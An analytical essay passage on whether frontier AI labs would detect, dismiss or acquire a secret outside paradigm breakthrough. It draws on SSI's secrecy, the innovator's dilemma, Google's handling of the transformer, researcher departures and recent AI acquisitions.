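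Some people outside SSI know more about its research than the public does. NVIDIA, which also sells chips to frontier labs, invested in July 2026 after what it called "rare access" to SSI's research. Globes lists Alphabet, Google's parent company, among the other investors. Daniel Gross, one of SSI's founders, left for Meta's superintelligence lab in June 2025, around the time Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI. Any of them could have a good idea of what kind of method SSI is pursuing. No public evidence shows that a frontier lab has learned the recipe, but a lab that had would be unlikely to announce it.

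SSI shows that a closely watched company can keep its technical work out of public view for more than two years. It's weaker evidence that someone could hide a breakthrough, because outsiders can't tell whether SSI has made one. If it hasn't, its employees and investors have had much less to talk about.

### What would push a group to disclose

Companies like SSI have to tell some people about their work to grow. A good researcher will want to know what the job involves before accepting it, and unsuccessful candidates may take what they learned to a rival. Investors usually want evidence. SSI could avoid giving much because of its founders' reputations, and Radical Ventures thinks SSI's early funding had more to do with the people it had assembled than with anything it had demonstrated. An unknown team would probably have to show more.

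The need for compute is another reason for a neolab to show its research to other companies. Compute typically accounts for well over half of a neolab's spending, according to Radical Ventures, which is why chip suppliers often become investors. SSI's agreement with NVIDIA is meant to increase SSI's compute about tenfold. The frontier labs can also infer from NVIDIA's investment that a well-informed company saw the research and liked it, though NVIDIA also has an interest in gaining a large customer.

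Researchers also want credit, and publishing results helps them find their next job. Slightly more than half of 29 recent neolabs have released code, according to an Economist report cited in Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence*. Some of the others may have nothing worth releasing yet, but neolabs can clearly raise money and hire people without publishing.

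Most of these pressures would disappear in Byrnes's scenario. Sapient paid about $2 per chip-hour to train HRM-Text. At that price, two weeks on ten H100s would cost about $7,000. A few researchers could pay for the final training run from their savings, and probably for many earlier runs too. They also might not need to hire anyone.

The group would still want credit, and that desire might be strongest before it understood the importance of its discovery. Researchers who think they have an interesting toy model will probably post it online, as Byrnes expects. By the time the researchers see a reason for secrecy, the labs could already have the early code, leaving only the later improvements to hide.

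Someone who knows the recipe could also leave or talk. Suppose each such person has the same chance p of leaking it in a year, independently of the others. The chance that it stays secret through W person-years of work is then (1 − p)^W. The table uses two invented values of p.

| Person-years of work | Stays secret if p is 1% | Stays secret if p is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
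| 30 | 74% | 21% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |

In this simple model, the size of the team doesn't affect the chance of a leak, provided that a larger team finishes proportionately sooner. Thirty people working for a year have as many chances to leak as ten people working for three. The chance of a leak depends on the amount of work left. Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is low enough for a secret to have a fair chance of lasting. With the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, it would have practically none.

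Real leaks wouldn't be independent, since one argument between founders could send half the team elsewhere. Some would also do little damage. A departing employee might reveal only that the group was excited about something, and a lab could hear that about dozens of start-ups.

### Whether a secret group could do all the work

One reason to worry less about a secret project is that the small group running it would have to make every remaining discovery itself. After OpenAI's announcement, DeepSeek could tell that reinforcement learning for reasoning was worth a large effort. A group working alone in a new paradigm would have no such evidence about what to pursue, and it couldn't ask other specialists for help without revealing some of what it knew.

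But a secretive group can read everyone else's papers, so it would only need to find what is still missing from the public research.

The labs can read those papers too. If the public work is close to a working system, several groups may find the missing part independently, and keeping it secret would do little for the discoverer. If a lot is still missing, a small group will be slow. Five people would need six years to do 30 person-years of work, and Byrnes allows only two. Fifteen people could do it in two years, but they would need salaries, and probably an investor, who would want to know what the money was for.

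Secrecy would therefore help an outsider most if the missing idea took little work to develop but few other people would think of it, like wheels on suitcases. Such ideas exist, though a group can't count on having found one. Byrnes's scenario also doesn't depend on secrecy, because the labs could read an outsider's papers and not believe them.

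## Whether labs would dismiss the evidence

A lab's leaders might read the evidence for a new paradigm and do nothing because they wrongly believe the method can't work. Critics who accuse the labs of ideology mean this kind of belief. Leaders can hold onto it despite a good deal of evidence, because early results can nearly always be explained another way.

Leaders could also decide not to pursue a method they think may well work. They might judge, correctly, that the lab will earn more by using the same chips and people to improve language models this year. Or they might want to pursue the method but be unable to, because no team will give up its chips and nobody has the authority to make one do so.

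In all these cases, outsiders see a lab without a large project, but each leads to different behaviour later. A lab that has made a sound bet on language models will change its plans when the odds change. A lab that can't reorganise will stay slow even after everyone there is convinced, and will lose more time when it tries to scale the method. A lab with a mistaken belief will move only after a demonstration that its own experts can't explain away, which might come too late.

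### What a company gains by replacing its own product

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1962 that a company with a profitable product can gain less from a better one than a newcomer would, because the new profits partly replace the old. Economists call this the replacement effect. The invented figures below are total future profits in billions of dollars, before subtracting the $3 billion cost of developing the new product.

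| What happens | Established company | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody develops the new product | 10 | 0 |
| The established company develops it | 12 | 0 |
| The newcomer develops it | 3 | 6 |

If the established company feels safe, it compares $12 billion with $10 billion. The $2 billion gain doesn't cover the cost, so it keeps selling the old product. The newcomer would gain $6 billion and should go ahead.

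Richard Gilbert and David Newbery described the opposing motive in 1982. If the established company expects the newcomer to succeed, it can make $12 billion by getting there first or $3 billion by coming second. Because being first is worth an extra $9 billion, it should be willing to outspend the newcomer.

The decision therefore depends on q, the chance that a newcomer will develop the product if the company waits. Waiting is worth

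3q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 7q

and developing the product is worth 12 − 3 = 9, assuming that development succeeds and keeps the newcomer out. The company should act if q is above 1/7, or about 14%. A manager who thinks the method can't work will put q near zero and wait. A manager who understands the method well but thinks no newcomer is close will do the same.

The replacement effect matters less when the new product is worth more. If the new product were worth $1,000 billion, the established company would gain $990 billion, so losing the old product would hardly matter. A lab that believed a paradigm led to superintelligence would have little reason to protect its language models from it. The effect matters more while the paradigm looks like a modest improvement, as it probably would at first.

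Some labs also have more profit to protect than others. Google has a very profitable search business, while OpenAI was still making a loss at the start of 2026, according to NDTV Profit. But every lab has a limited supply of chips, and those it uses to test a new paradigm can't serve customers or train the next language model.

### Hard-disk makers that knew what was coming

Hard disk makers faced this choice each time a smaller disk came along. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied the industry from 1981 to 1998 and concluded that the fear of losing existing sales explains at least 57% of the gap in innovation between established firms and newcomers.

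Igami's 2013 draft of *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* reports that, over four changes of disk size, only about half of the established firms ever moved to the next size. Those that did moved about two years after the newcomers.

To find out why, Igami modeled the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch disks. Each year, a firm in the model decides whether to carry on as before, leave the industry or adopt the new disk, based partly on what its rivals will probably do. Igami estimated the development costs that best explained the firms' real decisions, then reran the model with one motive removed at a time.

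In one run, he split each established firm into two independent companies, one for old disks and one for new, and the gap fell by about half in the draft's version of the model. In another, firms ignored the chance to pre-empt their rivals, and the gap grew by 59%. So pre-emption sped up the established firms, but not enough to cancel the replacement effect. Higher costs don't explain their slowness either. They could add the new disk for less than half of what newcomers paid, although the newcomers' figure includes the cost of entering the industry.

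Everyone in the industry knew which disk size was coming next, so these firms didn't have to recognise a surprising discovery. Their delay shows that a company can understand a new technology, be well placed to make it, and still let others go first. The model assumes that firms look ahead and pursue profit, so it isn't a good test of how much stubbornness contributed to the delay.

A two-year delay would use up all the time that Byrnes allows between when a paradigm first becomes relevant and superintelligence. But a new paradigm might offer a lab far more than a smaller disk offered its makers, so a lab that understood the stakes should have less reason to wait.

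### Judging a new design by the old one's standards

Experts can also misjudge a design because it looks familiar. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) distinguishes knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how they work together. A company that makes large ceiling fans already knows about blades and motors, but would have to learn how they interact in a small portable fan. Its old assumptions about those interactions may mislead it, and are hard to notice because they are built into how the company organises its work.

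Henderson and Clark tested this idea on makers of aligners, the machines that position a patterned mask over a silicon wafer so that light can print circuits on it. They interviewed more than 100 people and collected figures on every development project from 1962 to 1986. The industry went through four redesigns that kept most of the core technology. Each time, a newcomer displaced the leading firm, usually after that firm had invested heavily in the new design.

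In 1973, Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners, machines that press the mask against the wafer, which can damage both. That year, Kasper introduced an aligner that could also hold the mask slightly above the wafer. This required a very precise gap, but Kasper only slightly modified the mechanism from its older machines. When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed errors elsewhere in the customers' manufacturing, because such errors had caused most of the trouble with contact aligners.

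Canon then introduced an aligner with a much better gap mechanism. A team at Kasper evaluated it by the criteria they used for their own aligners, which gave no weight to the improvement. They concluded that it was "merely a copy" of Kasper's machine. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

Kasper's engineers had no ideological objection to the new design, since they were selling a version of it. A lab could make a similar mistake with continual learning. A lab that scored a new system on benchmarks made for models with frozen weights might judge it a mediocre language model and miss its ability to improve over months of use.

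Incumbents can be slow to respond even to an obvious commercial success. When rivals brought out small, reliable copiers in the mid-1970s, Xerox took almost eight years to introduce a competitive one and lost half its market share. RCA built a prototype transistor radio in the 1950s but saw little reason to pursue it. Sony later succeeded with transistor radios using technology licensed from RCA, and RCA had great difficulty matching them.

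Henderson and Clark chose these cases to explain why leading companies fail, so the cases don't show how often leaders fail. The companies also had to redesign and manufacture physical products, whereas an AI lab with the code can rebuild a small system within days and test it on problems where the old design does badly.

### Google and the transformer

Google is the best-known example of an AI company that failed to exploit an important idea. Eight researchers there published the transformer in June 2017. More than five years later, OpenAI, a much smaller company, used it to build ChatGPT.

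Google hadn't dismissed the transformer. In October 2018 it introduced BERT, a transformer that analyses text, and a year later it was using BERT to interpret about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. OpenAI bet instead that a transformer trained to predict text would gain new abilities as it grew, an idea that Radical Ventures traces to Ilya Sutskever's earlier work on neural networks.

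The table compares some of the two companies' main language models. Google also built larger models that used only part of the network for each token, so parameter counts don't fully measure its effort.

| Year | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GPT, 0.1 billion parameters | BERT, 0.3 billion |
| 2019 | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | T5, 11 billion |
| 2020 | GPT-3, 175 billion | Meena, 2.6 billion |
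| 2021 | | LaMDA, up to 137 billion |
| 2022 | ChatGPT, size unpublished | PaLM, 540 billion |

GPT-3 was 16 times the size of Google's T5, and Google didn't publish details of PaLM until nearly two years after GPT-3. David Luan, who had worked on large models at both OpenAI and Google, attributed Google's lag to how it allocated computing power in a 2024 interview with the podcast Latent Space. He said researchers at Google Brain, the company's main AI group, had individual allowances, so anyone who wanted to train a giant model had to persuade many colleagues to give up theirs. OpenAI could concentrate its resources on one model more easily.

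Google also had a chatbot, Meena, long before ChatGPT. In January 2020, it reported that people judged 79% of Meena's replies sensible and specific, compared with 86% of human replies. But Google didn't offer a public demonstration, because of concerns about safety and bias. Meena's successor, LaMDA, followed in 2021.

Two of the researchers behind these chatbots, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted Google to do more with them. Shazeer had also co-invented the transformer. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that executives had repeatedly turned the two researchers down, saying the chatbot didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, a chatbot company.

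After ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, Google's managers defended their caution. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, told staff that a mistake would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's, according to CNBC. The concern was reasonable, since chatbots often confidently made false claims and people relied on Google for facts.

Google also had profits to protect. Search brought in about $162 billion in 2022, or 57% of Alphabet's revenue, mostly from advertisements beside the results. A chatbot that gave one direct answer would leave less room for advertisements and cost more to run. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. This doesn't prove that Google held back to protect search, but the replacement effect would have given it another reason to hold back, besides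 concern for its reputation.

Google's later behaviour also fits the invented example. While no rival had a popular chatbot, Google could wait without losing much. ChatGPT showed that someone else would supply the product, and 111 days after its release Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to some users. It could move quickly because Bard ran on a version of LaMDA. Google's new flagship model, Gemini, took longer, coming out just over a year after ChatGPT.

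Google's experts understood the transformer, used it and improved it. They were slower to see how much scale would add, and the way the company allocated chips made it harder to pursue scale. Google delayed releasing a chatbot mainly out of caution and commercial interest.

### Whether leading scientists hold a field back

Sutskever's conviction helped OpenAI bet on scale, but influential researchers can also discourage other people's ideas. The physicist Max Planck suggested that a new truth triumphs only when its opponents die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim in the life sciences.

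Azoulay and colleagues identified 12,935 leading researchers and studied the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They used an algorithm that compares the subjects of papers to define the small fields in which each had worked. They then compared these fields with similar ones whose leading researchers had survived.

After a star's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison fields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Most of the growth came from people who had done little work in the field before. Their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. These papers drew on newer ideas and mostly didn't build on the star's work.

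The stars don't seem to have kept these outsiders away deliberately. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that judge grant applications at the main American funder, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to challenge such a prominent figure. There is also weaker evidence that collaborators in influential positions could continue to discourage newcomers after the star's death.

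A famous advocate of language models at a frontier lab might discourage junior researchers from proposing alternatives, even without rejecting any proposals. The lab's leaders would then see few promising alternatives and could sincerely believe that none existed.

But the study is weak evidence about how scientists respond to a new paradigm. The newcomers mostly worked on a field's usual topics and didn't overturn its accepted ideas. Azoulay and colleagues also point out that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices. They warn against applying their results to fields that depend on expensive shared equipment, as frontier AI does.

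### Why LeCun, Silver and Tworek left

Some of the best-known people to leave the labs recently advocated an alternative paradigm. Their accounts are useful because they saw how decisions were made, but each was starting a company and had an interest in arguing that his old employer was taking the wrong approach. Researchers who got the resources they wanted had less reason to leave or to explain themselves in public.

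Yann LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave Meta at the end of the year to found a start-up. He had long argued that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they don't learn how the physical world works. Meta had still paid for his research on world models for years, and he thanked Mark Zuckerberg and other executives for supporting it. He said the research would fit better in an independent company because many of its uses lay outside Meta's business. In a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times, he was more critical of Meta's new AI leadership and its focus on language models. Meta planned to work with his start-up, which suggests that it saw some value in the approach, though not enough to make it a main project.

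Kahn (2026) broke the news of David Silver's departure from Google DeepMind on 30 January 2026, in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. Silver thinks language models are limited because they are built on human knowledge, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. He made this case publicly in April 2025, while still at DeepMind, in a paper with Richard Sutton, another leading expert on reinforcement learning.

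DeepMind's spokesperson confirmed that Silver had left and called his contributions "invaluable". That doesn't show whether DeepMind had refused him a large project, and he hasn't publicly blamed a refusal. According to The Decoder, he played a central role in building Gemini, so he knew the rival approach, language models, well. DeepMind's researchers disagree about how far language models can go. Google probably wouldn't have invested in Silver's company if it firmly believed his method couldn't work, but the investment cost much less than moving its own chips and staff would have.

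Jerry Tworek's reasons had more to do with OpenAI as an organisation. He wanted to do risky basic research and thought the company now prioritised measures such as user growth, according to The Decoder. Labs have to keep showing that they have the best model to keep users and justify their spending on chips. Teams have fixed responsibilities, which makes it hard to work across teams. Tworek also thinks that very high pay makes researchers reluctant to risk their jobs, so they look for quick successes.

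Tworek described the practical obstacles in an August 2026 interview, which 许 reported in *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*. Until recently, he said, the code for a new architecture was hard to write. If a small version worked, the researcher still had to get approval for much more computing power and find a team. Many ideas were dropped at that stage or lost out to steadily improving transformers. Tworek's company hopes that AI coding agents will make such experiments much faster, for example by cutting one from a month to a day. Labs have coding agents too, so their own researchers could also find it easier to test unfashionable ideas.

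The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's leaders had turned down Tworek's requests for more staff and computing power to study continual learning. Tworek's public account doesn't mention a specific refusal. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reportedly disagreed with his approach and thought the existing architecture more promising. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disputed the wider claim that the company was neglecting such work. He said long-term research still received most of OpenAI's compute and investment.

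If the report is right, someone with expertise considered Tworek's proposal and rejected it. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the rejection was a mistake. Pachocki doesn't seem hostile to new approaches in general, since Tworek credits him with helping to move compute decisively to reasoning models when they were still unproven.

The departures are better evidence of competition for resources than of a refusal to consider alternatives, but they could make labs more likely to dismiss alternatives in future. In Azoulay and colleagues' study, a star's death let newcomers bring different ideas into the field. But when a lab loses the most prominent critic of its main approach, the people who remain are more likely to agree with one another.

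### Do labs switch only when they have to?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander expects that labs won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling works, but will switch within a few months if scaling stops working.

The history of reasoning models contradicts the first part if "pursuing" includes small projects. Tworek recalls Sutskever telling OpenAI's whole staff in early 2019 that the company planned to train a huge generative model on all the data it could get, and then train it further with reinforcement learning. Researchers spent years exploring ways to do this, while plain scaling was still producing large gains, and the work eventually led to o1.

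But Alexander may be right about large commitments. OpenAI shifted compute decisively only after years of exploration. Similarly, DeepMind's work on world models has continued for years alongside language models without replacing them.

After o1 showed that the method worked, most rivals followed within months. Google released an experimental reasoning model 98 days after o1's preview, and xAI and Anthropic each introduced one within about five and a half months. Meta was slower and released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 without a reasoning version. Like DeepSeek with R1, these companies were only adding a training method to their existing transformers.

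DeepMind's move to language models is a better test. The lab was known for reinforcement learning. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and about 18 months later DeepMind published Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. By the end of 2023, language models were central to its work. DeepMind made this change even though its older methods were still succeeding.

OpenAI had changed course earlier, concentrating on language after spending its first few years on a wider range of research, including agents that played video games and a robot hand. So two of today's leading labs have already left a favoured approach for one that worked better, which is good evidence that ideology doesn't permanently stop labs from switching. But DeepMind published Gopher a year and a half after a large public demonstration, much longer than Alexander's few months. DeepMind may have started work on it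 much sooner, since labs often publish long after they begin a project.

Language models haven't stopped improving, so nobody has yet been able to test Alexander's prediction of a quick switch.

### What lab leaders and researchers expect

Several lab leaders have said that language models may not be enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in Cambridge in November 2023 that reaching human-level AI would take another breakthrough, although he still wanted to push language models much further. Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, estimated in December 2025 that one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary. He also said that about half of DeepMind's effort went into scaling and half into innovation. DeepMind hasn't published figures to check this against, and "innovation" probably includes many improvements to Gemini.

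Other researchers are more doubtful about current methods. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people in March 2025. Asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. About two-thirds of the respondents worked in universities, so the result is weak evidence of what the people who control the labs' budgets think. According to The Decoder, many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic still expect language models to make a lot of progress.

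A lab's leaders can believe that a breakthrough is coming and still turn down every proposal for one. Suppose they see 50 candidate paradigms and think there is an 80% chance that exactly one will work. If they can't tell the candidates apart, each has a 1.6% chance. That is far below the 14% at which the company in the invented example should commit, so the leaders could reasonably refuse to build any at scale. They should still pay for cheap tests of all 50, because a good result could show that one candidate is much more likely to work than the rest.

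## How labs buy, hire or copy outside work, and how fast

A lab whose leaders believe in an outside discovery still has to obtain it. In the earlier hypothetical cases comparing take-up time with exploitation time, a lab needed four months to obtain a method and three to scale it up. Past purchases and copies give some idea of whether those figures are realistic, though most involved much less than a new paradigm.

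### The auction for Geoffrey Hinton's company

The closest precedent dates from 2012, when deep learning was still an outsiders' method. Geoffrey Hinton had co-written a landmark 1986 paper on backpropagation, a method for working out how to adjust each weight in a neural network. According to 3M Inside Angle, most AI researchers made little use of it for more than two decades.

In autumn 2012 Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won ImageNet, a contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. With five guesses per picture, the Toronto network missed 15.3% of the pictures, while the runner-up missed 26.2%. The students had trained it cheaply, on two gaming graphics cards in about six days.

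Cade Metz describes the sale in *Genius Makers* (2021). The Chinese company Baidu offered the three about $12 million. Hinton then put their new company, DNNresearch, up for auction to find out what others would pay. It had no products and no staff besides its founders. That December he took bids by email from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe, during the field's main conference. Each bidder had an hour to raise the last offer by at least $1 million. 3M Inside Angle names the bidders as Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then an independent start-up.

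Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million and chose Google, although Baidu might have gone higher. *Idealists, Big Tech, and AI* (Hackford, 2021) gives the same price. The University of Toronto announced the sale on 12 March 2013 in *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013), without disclosing the terms.

Google could offer Hinton scale as well as money. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, told MIT Technology Review that the company had asked Hinton whether he would like to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's. A frontier lab could make a similar offer today to anyone who discovers a method that improves with scale.

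Google started copying before the purchase. In a June 2013 blog post, its photo-search engineers said they had built models like the winning one, using Google's own software for large neural networks. The models doubled the precision of their earlier methods. Google then bought the rights and launched the new photo search in May 2013. The engineers said the whole process took a little over six months. A team at Google had been training large neural networks since 2011, so the company already had much of the absorptive capacity it needed.

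Take-up was therefore very fast, at least for one product, once the evidence was undeniable, but the labs of the day had ignored weaker evidence for years. Buying the team didn't keep the method from anyone else, because its three members had published their paper and code. Facebook hired Yann LeCun in December 2013 to lead its AI research, Baidu hired the deep-learning researcher Andrew Ng in 2014, and Microsoft won ImageNet in 2015 with a network its own staff had designed.

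### Google's purchase of DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, one of the losing bidders, about 13 months after the auction. DeepMind had at least 50 staff and more than $50 million in funding, according to a Re/code report cited in ETCentric's *Deep Learning*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* reports that Google confirmed the purchase on Sunday, 26 January 2014, and agreed to set up an AI ethics board as part of the deal.

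In December 2013, DeepMind posted a paper on a program that learned seven Atari games from the pixels and the score, and beat earlier methods on six of them. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* claims that DeepMind hadn't done anything of note by the time Google bought it, which is unfair. Google completed the deal less than six weeks after the paper was posted, so it must have been interested before then. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, Elon Musk had invested in DeepMind and bragged about it to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, which may have prompted Google to buy it.

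Reported prices for DeepMind range from $400 million in Re/code to $650 million in The Spectator. That is $8 million to $13 million for each of its 50 people. Google paid almost $15 million each for Hinton and his students. Both prices reflect how few people could do the work. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, estimated in early 2014 that there were about 50 experts in the field worldwide and that about a dozen of them worked at DeepMind, according to MIT Technology Review.

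According to the *Book review*, Facebook made the highest offer, but Demis Hassabis turned it down because he thought Mark Zuckerberg didn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Hassabis also rejected a bid from Musk. A founder might likewise turn down a lab that has spent years dismissing their approach, even if it offers more money.

Google owned DeepMind as soon as it bought the company, but combining their work took longer. DeepMind kept using research software of its own choosing until April 2016, when it announced a move to Google's TensorFlow. It didn't need to complete that move to benefit from Google's computers, which it had already used for AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

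### Licensing the technology and hiring the staff

In an ordinary purchase, the buyer gets the company's staff, code, contracts and debts. Since 2024 large technology companies have often preferred a licence-and-hire deal, in which the buyer pays a start-up for permission to use its technology and hires the founders and the researchers it most wants. The start-up's investors receive much of the licence fee, and the rest of the company carries on or finds another buyer.

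Labs hire a company's staff and license its technology partly because this is faster than buying the company. American law requires companies to notify the government of large purchases of shares or assets, and usually to wait 30 days before completing them. An exclusive licence can count as an asset, but a non-exclusive one generally doesn't, and offering someone a job doesn't require the government's permission.

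Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, shows how quickly such a deal can happen. OpenAI's plan to buy it for about $3 billion collapsed on 11 July 2025. Google announced the same day that it was hiring Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers, and it reportedly paid $2.4 billion for them and a licence. Google released Antigravity, a coding tool that the former Windsurf staff helped build, 130 days after the announcement. Microsoft was slower after a similar deal with Inflection in March 2024, taking 17 months to show a large language model trained entirely in-house. But it could use OpenAI's models in the meantime, so it had little reason to hurry.

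A licence lets the buyer use the code, but it still needs the staff to explain and improve that code. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in August 2024 for a deal with Character.AI that brought back Noam Shazeer, the transformer co-inventor who had left in frustration three years earlier. He became a co-leader of Gemini but left for OpenAI less than two years after returning, according to Southern (2026), *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*. His colleagues had plenty of time to learn from him, but a lab that had just bought an unfamiliar paradigm would be in serious trouble if its discoverer left after a month.

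### Hiring one person at a time

A lab can also recruit researchers directly, without asking their employer. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the neolab Thinking Machines, a package that could be worth $1.5 billion over six years. Meta disputed that description. Tulloch refused the offer, then joined Meta in October.

Luke Metz moved even more often, working for three companies within a year. He left Thinking Machines for OpenAI in early 2026 and had joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs by August, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). He could legally take his general skills to each company.

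He couldn't legally take their code or documents. In 2018, Uber gave Waymo, Google's sister company, shares worth about $245 million to settle a dispute over trade secrets and an engineer Uber had hired. Agreements not to join a competitor can also delay a hire. California doesn't enforce them, but Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind held some British staff to them for up to a year. A one-year wait would be longer than the fast discoverer's exploitation time in the invented cases.

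A lab that tries to copy an outsider's work by hiring one person should have more success if the outsider is small. In a project with 500 staff, few people know how to build the whole system. In a group of eight, most probably do, and any of those people could rebuild it at a lab that gave them engineers and chips. The other seven would still be working, though, so the lab would be racing against them.

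### What companies bought from 2024 to 2026

The following table gives some of the best-known deals. Most of the prices come from press reports.

| Date | Deal | Route | Price | What the buyer gained | Different paradigm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft and Inflection | Licence and hire | $650 million | Language-model staff | No |
| June 2024 | Amazon and Adept | Licence and hire | About $330 million | Staff building language-model agents | No |
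| August 2024 | Google and Character.AI | Licence and hire | $2.7 billion | Language-model staff | No |
| June 2025 | Meta and Scale AI | 49% stake and hiring | $14.3 billion | A data supplier and its chief executive | No |
| July 2025 | Google and Windsurf | Licence and hire | $2.4 billion | Coding-tool staff | No |
| January 2026 | OpenAI and founders of Thinking Machines | Hiring | Unknown | Language-model staff | No |
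| November 2026 | Meta and Conductor | Purchase | Undisclosed | A coding product and its staff | No |
| November 2026 | AMD and World Labs | Purchase | $8.2 billion | World-model staff and products | Yes, but AMD isn't a frontier lab |

Meta's purchase of Conductor is typical of what the labs have been buying. Dina (2026) reports in *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel* that the start-up will join Meta's Superintelligence Labs. Conductor lets a programmer give several AI agents different parts of a job, but the agents run on models from other companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Playtech's *Meta cumpără un startup de AI* (2026).

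The exception is World Labs, which AMD bought for $8.2 billion in shares, according to Deutscher's *AMD acquires world model developer World Labs for $8.2B* (2026). The computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li launched the company in September 2024, and it raised $1.23 billion before the sale, according to ABC Money's *AMD Closes $8.2bn World Labs Deal, Hires Fei-Fei Li* (2026). Its main product, Marble, generates 3D environments from text, pictures or video.

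AMD, which designs chips, had been a technical partner of World Labs since 2025, when the two began adapting the start-up's models to AMD's chips (World Labs, 2026). The researchers will continue their work on large models inside AMD, according to SocialMag's *Rachat de World Labs*. A frontier lab that wanted this team would now have to hire its members from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The lab may still be able to study the results, because World Labs promises widely accessible open models.

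The table is incomplete, so a frontier lab may have bought an obscure team working on something unusual. But labs can spend billions within days on people they want, and in the deals listed they spent the money on language models. That fits the earlier evidence that labs are reluctant to make large bets on alternatives. It may also mean that no alternative has yet produced a result worth billions to them.

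### How to sell an idea without giving it away

Some deals fail because the two sides can't agree on what the discovery is worth. Kenneth Arrow described this difficulty, known as Arrow's information paradox, in the same 1962 paper where he described the replacement effect. A buyer can't value an idea without knowing what it is, but once the seller has explained it, the buyer has the idea and no longer needs to pay.

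In some industries, patents let an inventor publish a design and still charge for its use. They protect a training method less well, because the owner can't easily tell who is using it. A confidentiality agreement has the same problem, and a lab with a similar project may refuse to sign one in case the seller later accuses it of theft.

A private demonstration would help, because the lab could send its own problems over the internet and check the answers. But the lab couldn't tell how much compute the system had used, or whether the system was secretly using a rented language model, unless someone inspected the machines and probably the code.

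Google inspected DeepMind's code before buying the company. In Metz's account, Jeff Dean asked to see it during a visit to London, and Hassabis hesitated before agreeing. After about 15 minutes with one of DeepMind's engineers, Dean was satisfied that the people who wrote the code knew what they were doing. That was probably too little time to memorise their methods.

The economists James Anton and Dennis Yao showed in 1994 that an inventor can sometimes get paid even after revealing the whole idea. Suppose an idea would earn a lab $100 billion if no rival had it, but only $30 billion if one rival did. If the lab refused to pay after hearing the idea, the inventor could sell it to the rival, which would cost the lab $70 billion. The lab should be willing to pay a large part of that sum to prevent the sale.

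This works only if there is another potential buyer, but there are several frontier labs. It also gives the lab that wins the deal a reason to hire the whole team, since anyone left out could still reveal the idea. So if the discoverer wants to sell, the information paradox is more likely to delay a sale than to prevent it.

### Founders who refuse and authorities that object

Meta tried to buy Ilya Sutskever's company, SSI, in 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that November that he had refused, and that only his co-founder Daniel Gross had left SSI for Meta. Gross had been chief executive, and his background was mainly in investing and start-ups, so Meta gained much less technical knowledge than it would have from buying the company.

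Neolabs can turn down offers because investors have given them so much money. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 of them, which together raised about $40 billion in three years. Neolabs that run out of money are easier to buy. Radical Ventures also expects some teams to break up as established companies offer their members ten times the pay.

Refusals also affect which discoveries labs get. A founder with good private evidence that a method leads to superintelligence should ask for far more than one who has doubts. If a lab can't tell the two apart, it will offer both the same middling price, which only the doubter will accept. Labs could then buy several start-ups whose methods disappoint and still miss the one that leads to superintelligence.

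A buyer's existing partners can also complicate an acquisition. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf reportedly ran into trouble because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology.

Competition authorities have so far done little to stop licence-and-hire deals. In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger it could investigate. It then cleared the deal because Inflection wasn't a strong enough competitor for its loss to matter much. Inflection's staff had been working at Microsoft for months by then, so a longer inquiry would have come too late to delay the transfer of knowledge. Radical Ventures reports that scrutiny of these deals is increasing, and a future buyer might have to wait for approval.

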